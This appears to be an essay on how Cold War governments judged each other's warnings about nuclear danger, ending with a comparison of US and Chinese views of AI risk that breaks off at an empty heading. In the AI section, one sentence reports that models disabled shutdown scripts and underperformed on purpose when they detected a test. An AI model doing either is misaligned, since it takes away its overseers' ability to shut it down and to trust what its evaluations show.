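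On 31 July 1963, Beijing denounced the Partial Test Ban Treaty as a great fraud. It accused the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union of trying to consolidate their nuclear monopoly while leaving themselves free to test underground, make more bombs and use them. It proposed instead that all countries destroy their nuclear weapons completely. China had none to give up, just as the Soviet Union had none when Gromyko proposed his convention in 1946. But Beijing's complaint about the treaty's effects was accurate. The three powers had carried out hundreds of tests between them, while China was a little over a year from its first, which it carried out above ground in October 1964. A freeze usually hurts the countries that are behind more, and this one would have stopped China shortly before it had a bomb of its own.

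American documents reveal much more than Beijing could have proved at the time. President Kennedy raised China's nuclear programme with Khrushchev at their Vienna summit in June 1961 and got no response. In January 1963 Averell Harriman, one of his senior diplomats, suggested to him that the two superpowers together might "compel China to stop nuclear development". A few weeks later the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs how to "persuade or compel" China to accept a test ban. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) describes their answer, which included options ranging from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on Chinese weapons facilities. The Chiefs thought joint action with the Soviet Union was the best method, but admitted that nothing, not even open military force, was certain to bring China into a test ban.

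In May McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, invited Dobrynin to discuss the Chinese problem privately, but Dobrynin declined. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in his diary that a White House meeting on 21 June about the coming test-ban negotiations turned to an "accidental drop" on China's nuclear sites. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) points out that the State Department's official history omits the passage.

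On 15 July, as the treaty talks opened, Kennedy told his negotiator, Harriman, to find out how Khrushchev thought Chinese nuclear development might be limited or prevented, and whether Khrushchev would take Soviet action or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. On 31 July, the day Beijing denounced the treaty, a senior Pentagon official asked for a contingency plan for a conventional attack on China's weapons plants.

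William Foster, who ran the American disarmament agency, recalled a year later that Kennedy used to think aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities. In 1988 McGeorge Bundy dismissed such discussions as mere talk. That description was incomplete, because Burr and Richelson found many reconnaissance flights, military plans and approaches to Soviet diplomats. Bundy himself had written "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike in 1964, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*.

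Wang (2020) argues that Washington used the test ban to exploit the Sino-Soviet quarrel and stifle the Chinese nuclear programme, but the wider record of the negotiations suggests that China was less central. According to the National Security Archive, the American position reflected world opinion, pressure from allies, the state of the Soviet programme and concern about the spread of nuclear weapons in general. The idea of a test ban went back to the 1950s, well before Kennedy began to worry about a Chinese bomb. He would probably have wanted some treaty even if China had had no nuclear programme, but he also hoped to use the treaty against that programme.

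Beijing was thus right about an important American aim, though fallout was still just as harmful. The Chinese had less reason to suspect Moscow of joining a plot. Khrushchev had cut off nuclear aid to China and signed a treaty he knew it opposed, which must have looked like collusion. But in the records historians have found, he and Dobrynin kept refusing the American overtures. The refusals were private, so they did nothing to reassure Mao.

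The two governments also disagreed about how dangerous a Chinese bomb would be. One adviser recalled that Kennedy expected China's first test to be the worst event of the 1960s. In October 1963 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that a nuclear China would pose no major threat to American interests and would not change the balance of power in East Asia. According to a State Department study from the same month, quoted by the National Security Archive, a bomb would have "direct military value" to China by deterring attacks on its territory, which was close to Mao's own reasoning. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's advisers opposed an unprovoked American strike but still looked for ways to act jointly with the Soviet Union. China tested its bomb a month later without interference.

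### Two gestures that failed to convince

Washington sometimes tried to show good faith by giving something up or offering to. In November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile, without asking for anything in return. Ken Alibek, who later became deputy head of the secret Soviet programme and then emigrated, wrote that he and his colleagues thought the Americans had merely hidden their work better. Both countries signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, but the Soviet Union then greatly expanded its programme.

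The renunciation was genuine, but it was weak evidence of American good faith for two reasons. Nixon's advisers saw little military use for germ weapons in a country with thousands of nuclear ones, so giving them up was a smaller sacrifice than it seemed. And nobody outside the United States could check that the work had stopped, because neither the renunciation nor the treaty provided for inspections. American deception may also have added to Soviet disbelief. The historian and former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that American counter-intelligence used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing secret programme, apparently to make the Soviet Union waste money.

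Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, announced in March 1983, was a plan to protect the United States from ballistic missiles, partly with weapons in space. Soviet leaders saw it as a shield that would let the Americans strike first. Reagan answered that the United States would share the technology once it worked, so that both sides could safely give up their missiles. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev said he couldn't take the offer seriously because the United States wouldn't even share milking machines.

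Reagan was probably sincere in offering to share missile defense technology, since he kept making the offer in private and over the doubts of his own officials. But he was asking Moscow to accept an American defense now in exchange for technology that a later president would have to hand over, and he had no power to bind that president. Gorbachev's remark about milking machines was fair, because American restrictions on selling ordinary equipment to the Soviet Union were evidence of how the government behaved when it wasn't trying to impress anyone.

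The dispute eased because the Soviet leadership came to see Reagan's programme as less dangerous, and trust had little to do with it. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident, argued publicly after his return from exile that the programme would never produce anything of military significance, so Gorbachev could safely agree to cut nuclear weapons without stopping it. His argument did not rely on Reagan's assurances about sharing. Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and Nuclear Reductions* reports that the Soviet leadership endorsed Sakharov's view two weeks later.

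Moscow kept rejecting American offers of cooperation on missile defence until the autumn of 1991. According to Podvig (2000), in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*, its standing reasons were its beliefs that no defence could really be limited and that no American proposal to cooperate could be serious. In September 1991, a month after the failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush proposed that the two countries permit limited defences and cooperate on them. Gorbachev agreed on 5 October to discuss the proposal, for what Podvig calls "no apparent reason". The Soviet Union broke up before the talks could make progress.

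## Why did Washington suspect Soviet appeals to the nuclear danger?

Moscow also appealed to the nuclear danger, and American officials usually took its appeals for propaganda. Few Soviet records are open, so much of the evidence about Moscow's motives must come from what Soviet governments did at the time.

### The Stockholm Appeal

In March 1950 a communist-led peace committee met in Stockholm under the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie and asked people everywhere to sign a short text. In it, the committee called for a ban on atomic weapons under strict international control and declared that any government that used them first would be a war criminal. About 500 million people signed, according to a count repeated in the Institute of National Remembrance's *Warsaw event of the communists of the world*. That total is a poor measure of public opinion, because citizens of communist countries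 could hardly refuse to sign.

In June 1950 the American embassy in Moscow thought the peace campaign gave "every sign of becoming a primary Soviet theme", according to the Office of the Historian at the State Department. On 22 June Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, called it a "Trojan dove" manoeuvre, according to Papers Past's *Soviet "Peace" Talk Is "Trojan Dove"*. Three days later North Korea invaded South Korea with Soviet arms. Soviet documents released in the 1990s show that Stalin had approved the invasion that spring, as the campaign began collecting signatures. The Marx Memorial Library's *The Threat of Nuclear War and the Stockholm Appeal*, a sympathetic account, records that the committee behind the campaign soon became the World Peace Council, which condemned the American role in Korea and rejected both pacifism and the non-aligned peace movement.

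The terms also favoured Moscow. The United States had several hundred atomic bombs in 1950 and the Soviet Union only a few, so a ban would have removed the West's main counterweight to the Soviet army. The first-use clause applied mostly to the Americans, who expected to need the bomb against an invasion of Western Europe. The appeal mentioned control but didn't explain how it would work, a gap that had also weakened Gromyko's draft in 1946.

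Acheson was right about the motive. Stalin would have backed the petition whether or not he thought atomic war was likely, so his support was not evidence about the danger. But the danger was real, because the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in August 1949 and an atomic war could now devastate both countries.

American officials came to suspect the signers as well as the sponsor. The House Committee on Un-American Activities' *Report on the Communist "Peace" Offensive* (April 1951) called the petition a campaign to "disarm and defeat" the United States. The Justice Department prosecuted W. E. B. Du Bois, the historian and civil rights leader, because the small group he worked with to circulate the petition had not registered as a foreign agent. The judge acquitted him in November 1951. Many Western signers were simply afraid of the bomb, and for years afterwards Americans who voiced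 that fear had to show that they weren't speaking for Moscow.

### Fallout and the people who warned of it

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini, in the Marshall Islands. The explosion was about 15 megatons, roughly two and a half times what the bomb's designers had expected. The fallout sickened islanders downwind and the 23 crewmen of a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one crewman died that September. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the White House press secretary that the boat was probably a communist spy ship.

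Soviet diplomats took up the call for a test ban. According to Time's *Who called the Geneva test-ban conference?*, "Russian propagandists were clamoring for a ban" from 1955 to 1957, while President Eisenhower would discuss one only as part of a larger disarmament package. Soviet support could do an idea more harm than good. During the 1956 election, Eisenhower's opponent, Adlai Stevenson, proposed ending hydrogen bomb tests. Shortly before the vote, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, praised the proposal in a letter to Eisenhower, and Republicans used the letter against Stevenson.

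The two sides in the health dispute could agree on the physics and still reach opposite conclusions. If fallout gave everyone an extra one-in-100,000 chance of dying of cancer, no individual would need to worry much, but 30,000 of the three billion people then alive would die from it. The Atomic Energy Commission preferred to talk about the individual risk, while its critics preferred to talk about the total number of deaths. They also disagreed about whether very small doses cause any cancer at all, which nobody could settle at the time.

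Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning American chemist, gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear testing in January 1958, signed by more than 9,000 scientists from many countries. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee on internal security summoned him and demanded the names of the people who had helped collect the signatures. Pauling refused because he expected the senators to target them. The subcommittee did not charge him with contempt, but it published a report linking him to communist peace campaigns. Whether Pauling had communist friends had no bearing on how much cancer fallout causes, and the critics of testing had the better case on that question. In 1997 the American National Cancer Institute estimated that radioactive iodine from the Nevada tests alone would cause between 10,000 and 75,000 thyroid cancers in the United States.

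Moscow's own beliefs are harder to establish, but the Soviet government used one scientist's sincere warning for as long as it was convenient. In the late 1950s Andrei Sakharov, who was then designing hydrogen bombs, calculated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually claim about 10,000 victims over many generations. Khrushchev approved publishing these findings, which suited Soviet diplomacy. When Sakharov argued against a new series of Soviet tests in 1961, Khrushchev told him in front of colleagues to leave politics to the politicians. The series went ahead and included the largest explosion ever made, about 50 megatons.

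### The Geneva experts

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop nuclear testing and appealed to the other nuclear powers to do the same. According to a history in ICAAD's online archive on the Marshall Islands tests, the Soviets had finished their largest test series to date only days before. The Americans were about to begin a large series of their own, called Hardtack. Belmark's defence minister would have been suspicious of the timing.

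The Americans also wanted testing to stop when it suited them best. In April Eisenhower's science advisers judged that a lasting halt as soon as possible after the Hardtack tests would be "greatly to the technical advantage" of the United States, because it would preserve a lead the country could not otherwise keep. Their report is in another ICAAD document. A government working group whose findings the Office of the Historian has published also thought it undesirable to stop before Hardtack was over.

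The Soviet announcement put Eisenhower under heavy political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. He and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed with Khrushchev to let scientists study whether a test ban could be policed. The scientists met in Geneva as the Conference of Experts from 1 July to 21 August 1958. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville calls the conference in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West, although three Soviet allies sent separate delegations.

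The experts had to work out how large a secret explosion would have to be before instruments could detect it. They did not have to decide whether a ban was a good idea or whether either government was honest. Tests in the air were fairly easy to detect, but underground tests were harder because their tremors look like those of small earthquakes. The experts agreed on a network of about 170 land stations and some ships that could identify most underground explosions down to five kilotons, roughly a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors could visit the sites of the remaining suspicious tremors.

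The conference made real progress in seven weeks. Soviet scientists accepted, in principle, a network with monitoring stations on Soviet soil, and Western scientists agreed that a test ban could be policed, which many officials in Washington had denied. The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing for a year once negotiations began.

However, the five-kiloton figure rested on little evidence. Time's *The Atom* traces the American estimate to a single 1957 test in Nevada, Rainier, which was only 1.7 kilotons and was the sole underground explosion for which the experts had seismic measurements. In October 1958 the Americans fired several more underground shots in the Hardtack II series, and the tremors were weaker and harder to tell from earthquakes than they had expected from Rainier. The number of unidentified tremors above the five-kiloton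 level rose about tenfold. An ICAAD document records that an Air Force unit first noticed the problem, and that the White House published the revised conclusions on 5 January 1959.

The Soviet delegates suspected a trick because the Americans had signed a technical agreement and then, four months later, produced measurements from their own test site that justified more inspectors in the Soviet Union. But the data were genuine. James Fisk, who had led the Western delegation at Geneva and had good reason to want the conclusions reached there to stand, told American officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than those from Rainier, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*.

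Albert Latter, an American physicist at the RAND Corporation, then raised a further difficulty. He calculated that a country could cheat by setting off an explosion in an enormous underground cavity, which would muffle the signal by a factor of about 300. Hans Bethe, a physicist who favoured a ban, had to present this theory to the Soviet delegation in late 1959. He later wrote that he was embarrassed, because the theory implied that the Russians would cheat on a massive scale. The Office of the Historian's *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group*, produced by a group that included both men, reviewed detection in light of the new information. A 1966 experiment in a Mississippi salt cavity partly confirmed the theory, muffling the signal by a factor of about 70.

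In 1960 American officials were considering a ban on underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. This limit would have banned tests over two kilotons under the Soviet interpretation of the Hardtack II data, but allowed tests of ten kilotons or more under the American one. A second memorandum with the same title, also from the Office of the Historian, shows that the Americans understood this difference and knew the limit would restrict Moscow more than Washington if the Soviets followed their own interpretation.

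Later research largely supported the optimists. Over the next thirty years the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, which gave seismologists ample practice. By the late 1960s their methods had reached the standard that governments had wanted in 1963, and the network planned at Geneva would have done better still. One reason for the earlier pessimism was that the Hardtack II measurements came from Nevada, where the deep rock absorbs tremors unusually well. They were accurate for Nevada, but they made a Soviet test in Kazakhstan seem easier to hide than it was.

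Americans also had reasons for distrust that were unrelated to seismology. In September 1961, after nearly three years without Soviet or American tests, the Soviet Union resumed testing before the Geneva talks had formally ended. It must have been preparing for months. By early 1963 the dispute over inspections had narrowed to whether there would be three a year, as Khrushchev had offered, or seven, as Kennedy wanted, and neither would move. They settled for the treaty that China denounced as a fraud. It left out underground tests largely because of American doubts about detection, but those doubts don't explain the extra years of fallout, since Khrushchev had rejected Eisenhower's April 1959 offer to ban only atmospheric tests.

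### The freeze

By 1982 American campaigners had built a mass movement for a nuclear freeze, a mutual halt to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Congress was considering two rival resolutions, one for an immediate freeze and another, endorsed by President Reagan, for a freeze at "equal and sharply reduced levels". According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), their basic difference was over the strategic balance. Supporters of an immediate freeze thought the superpowers were roughly equal, while opponents thought the Soviet Union was ahead in important respects and that a freeze would preserve its lead. Honest people could take either side in this dispute about relative gains.

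In October 1982, Reagan told an audience in Ohio that the movement was inspired by "some who want the weakening of America" and who were manipulating sincere people (The Michigan Daily, 1983). At a press conference in November, he said there was no question that foreign agents had helped to "instigate" and create it.

Reagan's staff then looked for support for his statement. The Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982) contains a memo of 8 January 1983 in which William Clark, the national security adviser, assured Reagan that the FBI's testimony to Congress "directly supports your statement". Clark quoted Edward O'Malley, a senior FBI official, on KGB money passed to the American Communist Party and on party members' part in a huge New York rally on 12 June 1982. But he also quoted O'Malley's remark that they were not responsible for the large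 turnout. According to Time's *The KGB*, O'Malley said elsewhere that the KGB had not "significantly" manipulated the American movement.

*Young Releases FBI Report* (1983), in the Congressional Record, reprints a March 1983 FBI report which found that the Soviet effort was extensive. The US Peace Council, an affiliate of the World Peace Council that had grown out of the Stockholm campaign, had at least one seat on the rally's executive committee. Its representatives pressed the organisers to criticise only American weapons. The organisers compromised by aiming mainly at the United States, arguing that Moscow already supported a mutual freeze. Yet the FBI did not believe that the Soviets had a dominant role in the movement or that they "directly control or manipulate" it. The overwhelming majority of the marchers belonged to independent groups and had legitimate worries about nuclear weapons.

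Moscow was trying to exploit the movement, as Reagan said, but he was wrong to suggest that Moscow had created it. The FBI also noted that Soviet influence was hard to measure, because a movement that shared Moscow's goals would support the same policies whether or not Moscow was involved. Agreement with Soviet policy was therefore weak evidence of Soviet control.

Other conduct was stronger evidence against Soviet sincerity. In January 1983 the head of the official Soviet Peace Committee announced that groups from the Eastern bloc would boycott a peace conference in West Berlin because its organisers blamed East and West equally for the tension. East Germany arrested twelve pacifists who had applied to attend. A government concerned mainly with nuclear war would have had little reason to treat even-handed critics of nuclear weapons as enemies. None of this bears on whether a freeze would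 have made war less likely. The charge of manipulation did not stop the movement in Congress, where the House of Representatives passed a weakened freeze resolution that May.

### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 five American scientists, known by their initials as TTAPS, published a study in *Science* arguing that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would block the sun. In their main scenario, 10,400 weapons with a total force of 5,000 megatons produced 225 million tons of smoke. For more than a week, less than 5 per cent of normal sunlight reached the ground across the northern middle latitudes, and temperatures on land stayed below freezing for about three months. If they were right, a country might starve even after launching a perfectly successful first strike.

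Soviet scientists had joined the research on nuclear winter almost at once. American intelligence agencies examined their work in the CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984). Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, probably learned of the idea at an international meeting and assigned it to the academy's computer centre, where about twenty people worked under Vladimir Aleksandrov. They published a report in English within four months of seeing the American data, which was very fast by Soviet standards. A single simulation took 40 hours on their computer, compared with about eight minutes on an American Cray.

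The results were poor. Aleksandrov's group assumed roughly 700 million tons of smoke, compared with American estimates of 100 to 300 million, and assumed that the smoke and dust would absorb all the sunlight instead of 50 to 70 per cent. They calculated that the United States would cool by about 40°C, compared with about 10°C in Western models that also allowed for the warmth of the oceans. Soviet scientists admitted some of these errors in private while repeating the conclusions in public, and one wrote that 100 to 150 megatons would be enough to end life on earth. Other Soviet scientists objected. The climatologist Mikhail Budyko complained that small changes in such models could produce very different results.

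The agencies concluded that Moscow's main aim was political: to get Western scientists to persuade their publics that the American arsenal was too large. They did not treat this motive as evidence about the climate. They expressly made no judgement on whether the hypothesis was true, and admitted that nobody knew what Soviet leaders privately thought. This approach matches the updating rule for distrusted warnings. Because the Soviet papers had borrowed their data and models from the United States, a reader could ignore them all and still have nearly all the evidence.

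Some of that evidence came from the American government's own laboratories. In 1983 scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory estimated that a full-scale war could cut the light reaching the northern hemisphere by 90 per cent or more and cool the continents by up to 30°C, according to an archive text reposted by Portside (2024). The National Security Archive notes that Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible". Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000, later claimed that the KGB had invented the idea to stop the deployment of American missiles in Europe. That is very hard to believe, because the research originated in America.

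The intelligence agencies also suggested that if Soviet leaders took the danger seriously, they might start storing enough food for civilians to survive a year without a harvest. The agencies reported no such stockpiling and expected no change in Soviet weapons programmes. But the United States would have failed a similar test, since neither government changed its forces in response to the science. In 1985 American attack planners did not consider how much smoke and dust their targets would produce, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. The defence secretary's report to Congress that March, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985), discussed the hypothesis alongside the modernisation of American weapons and missile defence, both of which the administration already wanted.

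Mikhail Gorbachev may have been an exception. In a 2000 interview, he said American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. A retired leader has some incentive to remember things that way, but Gorbachev did pursue deep cuts in nuclear weapons while in power.

The hypothesis has survived, with large uncertainties. A committee of the American National Academies found in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) that many older studies assumed far more warheads than countries now have, and it proposed 2,000 as a plausible baseline for a large war. Nobody knows well how much of a modern city would burn, how much soot would reach the stratosphere, or how quickly rain would wash it out. Soot that stays below the stratosphere falls within days or weeks, while soot that reaches it can block sunlight for years. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect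 Climate?*, describes scientists as divided. The effects of a great deal of high-altitude soot are less uncertain. Participants in Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) reviewed models in which the largest amounts cooled the planet by more than the last ice age did. The Soviet claim that 100 megatons would finish off mankind was exaggerated and has no such support.

### Gorbachev's moratorium

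At the end of July 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. The Reagan administration dismissed this as propaganda. Its officials said that Moscow had just completed a busy programme of tests and could easily pause, and that nobody could verify a ban. Many of them remembered that the Soviet Union had announced a halt to testing in 1958 after finishing a series of tests, and that it had broken a moratorium in 1961. Reagan instead invited Soviet experts to Nevada to measure an American test with their own instruments. Moscow declined because accepting would have made testing look respectable.

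The moratorium required little of the Soviet Union at first, because Gorbachev had promised only five months. But he extended it repeatedly, once in his televised speech after the Chernobyl accident, and it lasted almost nineteen months. The United States carried out more than twenty tests in that time. The Soviet Union therefore gave up more with every extension, and its generals and weapons designers grew increasingly unhappy. If Gorbachev had wanted only an advantage in weapons, he would presumably have resumed testing once it was clear that Reagan would not join. He might, however, have continued the moratorium to embarrass Washington, since each American test made good publicity for Moscow. He probably had both safety and advantage in mind, because a test ban would have slowed the arms race and also hampered American work on a space weapon powered by nuclear explosions.

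He could answer the objection about verification more directly. In May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed that each side's scientists could set up seismic stations near the other's test site. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the council, arranged this with Velikhov, the official whom American intelligence had identified as the promoter of nuclear winter. By July American seismologists were recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the main Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk. Neither government ran the project, and the Americans were private citizens with their own instruments, so they could report what they found without relying on Moscow's word.

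The stations showed that the Soviet government would admit foreign instruments to a region it had kept closed for decades, which a government planning to cheat would have found risky. They also helped confirm that the rock in Kazakhstan carries tremors much better than the rock in Nevada.

This second finding bore on an American accusation. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union had probably broken it. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet explosions from their seismic magnitude. Suppose that magnitude rises by 0.8 for every tenfold increase in explosive force, and that an explosion in Kazakhstan registers 0.35 higher than the same explosion in Nevada. A formula based on Nevada would then overstate the force of a Soviet test by

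10^(0.35 / 0.8) ≈ 2.7 times,

and a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 410. The American government already made some correction for this difference, and enlarged it in 1986, but many seismologists thought that it had been too small. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged Soviet testing consistent with the limit. That year each government also measured an explosion at the other's test site.

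The stations did not persuade Reagan to stop testing. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to halt all but the smallest American tests for a year if the Soviet Union did the same and accepted monitoring, but it dropped the measure before the Reykjavik summit in October. The administration had also always argued that a country relying on nuclear weapons must test them. According to the National Security Archive, Pentagon officials had called testing a national security imperative since Nixon's time. Better seismology could address the fear of cheating but not this argument. The new openness also had limits. After the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it made the Americans at Karkaralinsk switch off their instruments during its tests. American tests continued until 1992, and the United States and Russia signed a comprehensive ban only in 1996.

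| Appeal | Was the danger real? | Was the motive mixed? | What did disbelief cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Appeal, 1950 | Yes | Many signers were sincere, but for Stalin it was a ploy | Little arms control, but it hurt Americans who had signed or circulated it |
| Test ban, 1954–63 | Yes, though small for any one person | Yes, on both sides | It helped to leave underground testing legal for decades |
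| Freeze and nuclear winter, 1982–85 | Yes for nuclear war; the severity of the winter is still uncertain | Soviet agencies exploited both; their leaders' beliefs are largely unknown | Unclear, since Washington had its own research and other objections to a freeze |
| Test moratorium, 1985–87 | Yes, if testing fed the arms race | Probably | Perhaps an earlier test ban, though Washington also wanted to keep testing |

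## Do the United States and China see the same dangers in AI?

Like "the danger" in Arvia's letter, "AI risk" can mean several things: loss of human control over AI systems, cyber or biological attacks by people using AI, military accidents, social and political disorder, or the rival's lead. Researchers comparing Washington and Beijing today have plenty of documents but no archives, so the comparison covers what people say in public, not why they say it.

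### Losing control of AI

President Xi Jinping has raised this danger in public more consistently than President Trump has. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Xi said at the White House in September 2026 that the two countries should "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control".

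"Human control" could mean that people can stop an AI system, or that the Chinese Communist Party can stop the people using it. Official Chinese documents have lately included more about the first. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has published an AI safety framework every year since 2024. According to China Daily (2025), the 2025 edition treated escape from human control as something that might happen if AI one day became self-aware. In its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 says that AI has already begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and that people should watch whether it exceeds their ability to predict and control it. The committee also cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts or deliberately performed badly when they detected a test.

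These frameworks mostly reflect the thinking of technical experts and policy advisers, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) said of the second edition. Other Chinese bodies rank the danger lower. The national emergency plan of February 2025 mentions AI. But the official guidelines for responding to AI emergencies refer only briefly to frontier risks, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter issue from Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that people might lose control of human-level AI, but made this a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely to happen soon. In July 2026, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that regulators were still mainly concerned with keeping AI output within political limits. By September the country's AI regulator was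 flagging loss of control and AI-assisted biology as risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Either official opinion changed quickly that summer or different offices disagree.

Trump has mostly dismissed the danger. He told reporters that September that "whoever wins with AI wins" and said a smart president would be enough to control AI, according to a New York Times report cited by Rendall and colleagues. His officials have been less dismissive. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which has "Winning the Race" in its title, recommended research on how to interpret and control AI systems.

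Some people in the American laboratories are much more alarmed. ABC News reports that a senior safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI will "kill all humans" within a decade at 10 per cent, and that a colleague resigned in protest at the company's recklessness. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Anthropic also raised existential dangers in its prospectus for investors. The prospectus is weaker evidence of belief than it looks, because lawyers prefer to list every possible risk in such documents. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, on the other hand, wrote in August 2026 about the need to speed up American innovation and slow rivals down.

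In Congress, there is concern both about China building advanced AI first and about losing control of it. In 2024 the commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI first. The following year Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced systems for government testing, including for loss of control.

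### Attacks, accidents and disorder

The two countries' views are closest on misuse. The Action Plan called for tests of whether frontier AI could help someone build a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack, and TC260 warns that AI lets unskilled people carry out complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language. In April 2026, Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in London and signed a joint statement. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing large-scale harm* (2026), they expected that within a year, groups with little technical skill would acquire some of the cyberattack methods that states use.

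This agreement is easiest when the attacker is a terrorist or a criminal, because neither government gains if the attack succeeds. *Non-State Actors' Misuse of AI and Its Impact on International Security*, a Tsinghua University collection by Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), covers only attackers of this kind. It grew partly out of talks with the Brookings Institution in Washington, yet it still includes a chapter on how perceptions of the risk differ. Attacks by states are more contentious. In November 2025 Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using its Claude model for largely automated espionage, and an American official who hears "AI-enabled cyberattack" may well think of China first.

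Military accidents seem to worry scholars more than leaders, although Xi and President Biden did agree in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, raises the less familiar problem that a government may find it harder to tell a malfunction from an attack as AI systems become more autonomous. If it mistakes a malfunction for an attack, its response could do more harm than the malfunction.

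Official priorities differ most on social disorder. Chinese regulators treat unlawful or politically unwelcome output as a safety problem, and the 2025 framework also warned of falling demand for labour. When OpenClaw, a program that lets AI agents act on a user's behalf, became a craze in China in early 2026, the Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". According to *AI Safety in China #26*, the manual warned that the software could spread misinformation. The American Action Plan, by contrast, told the government's standards institute to remove references to misinformation from its guidance on AI risk. It also called for the government to buy only models free of ideological bias, so both governments are concerned about chatbot output, though they object to different things.

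Each country also counts the other among the dangers. Americans talk about the danger of China taking the lead. The list of risks from China's TC260 includes countries using export controls to cut others off from chips, software and tools, a plain reference to the United States. If negotiators drew up a joint list of AI risks, each side would probably propose something that the other considers its own legitimate policy.

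### Scientists and companies

China's scientists gained their own AI safety organisation in February 2025, when the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) opened at an event beside the Paris AI summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its leading figures include Yao and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Its founders present it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Unlike those institutes, which test frontier models, CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad, though some of its members run tests, including on whether models could help users make dangerous chemicals.

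Singer and colleagues think that many of these experts sincerely worry about catastrophe, but that the government backed them mostly to gain a part in global discussions. CnAISDA's existence is therefore good evidence that Yao is worried but poor evidence that Xi is. CnAISDA did soon gain a platform at home. In July 2025 it hosted the first full session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned about chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*.

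Concordia AI also counts Chinese papers on frontier safety. In its 2025 report, it found about 26 a month in the year to May 2025, up from about 11 a month the year before. Concordia AI noted in a survey of the field that earlier tests had concentrated on toxic or politically sensitive text, while more work now deals with power-seeking and with chemical and biological misuse. Some of the increase in papers must come from the general growth of AI research, and the total depends on what Concordia counts as frontier safety. A better measure of priorities would be the share of all Chinese AI papers that deal with these risks, compared with the same share in America.

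Chinese companies say less about the dangers of AI than American ones do. The Asia Society's contacts in July 2026 thought the leading Chinese laboratories treated safety as a matter of obeying rules, although several argued that American limits on computing power left them less capacity for testing. But Thorbecke reports that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, co-wrote a recent paper that calls the behaviour of AI agents "untrustworthy". ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had also set up a safety department by October 2026.

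### What surveys can compare

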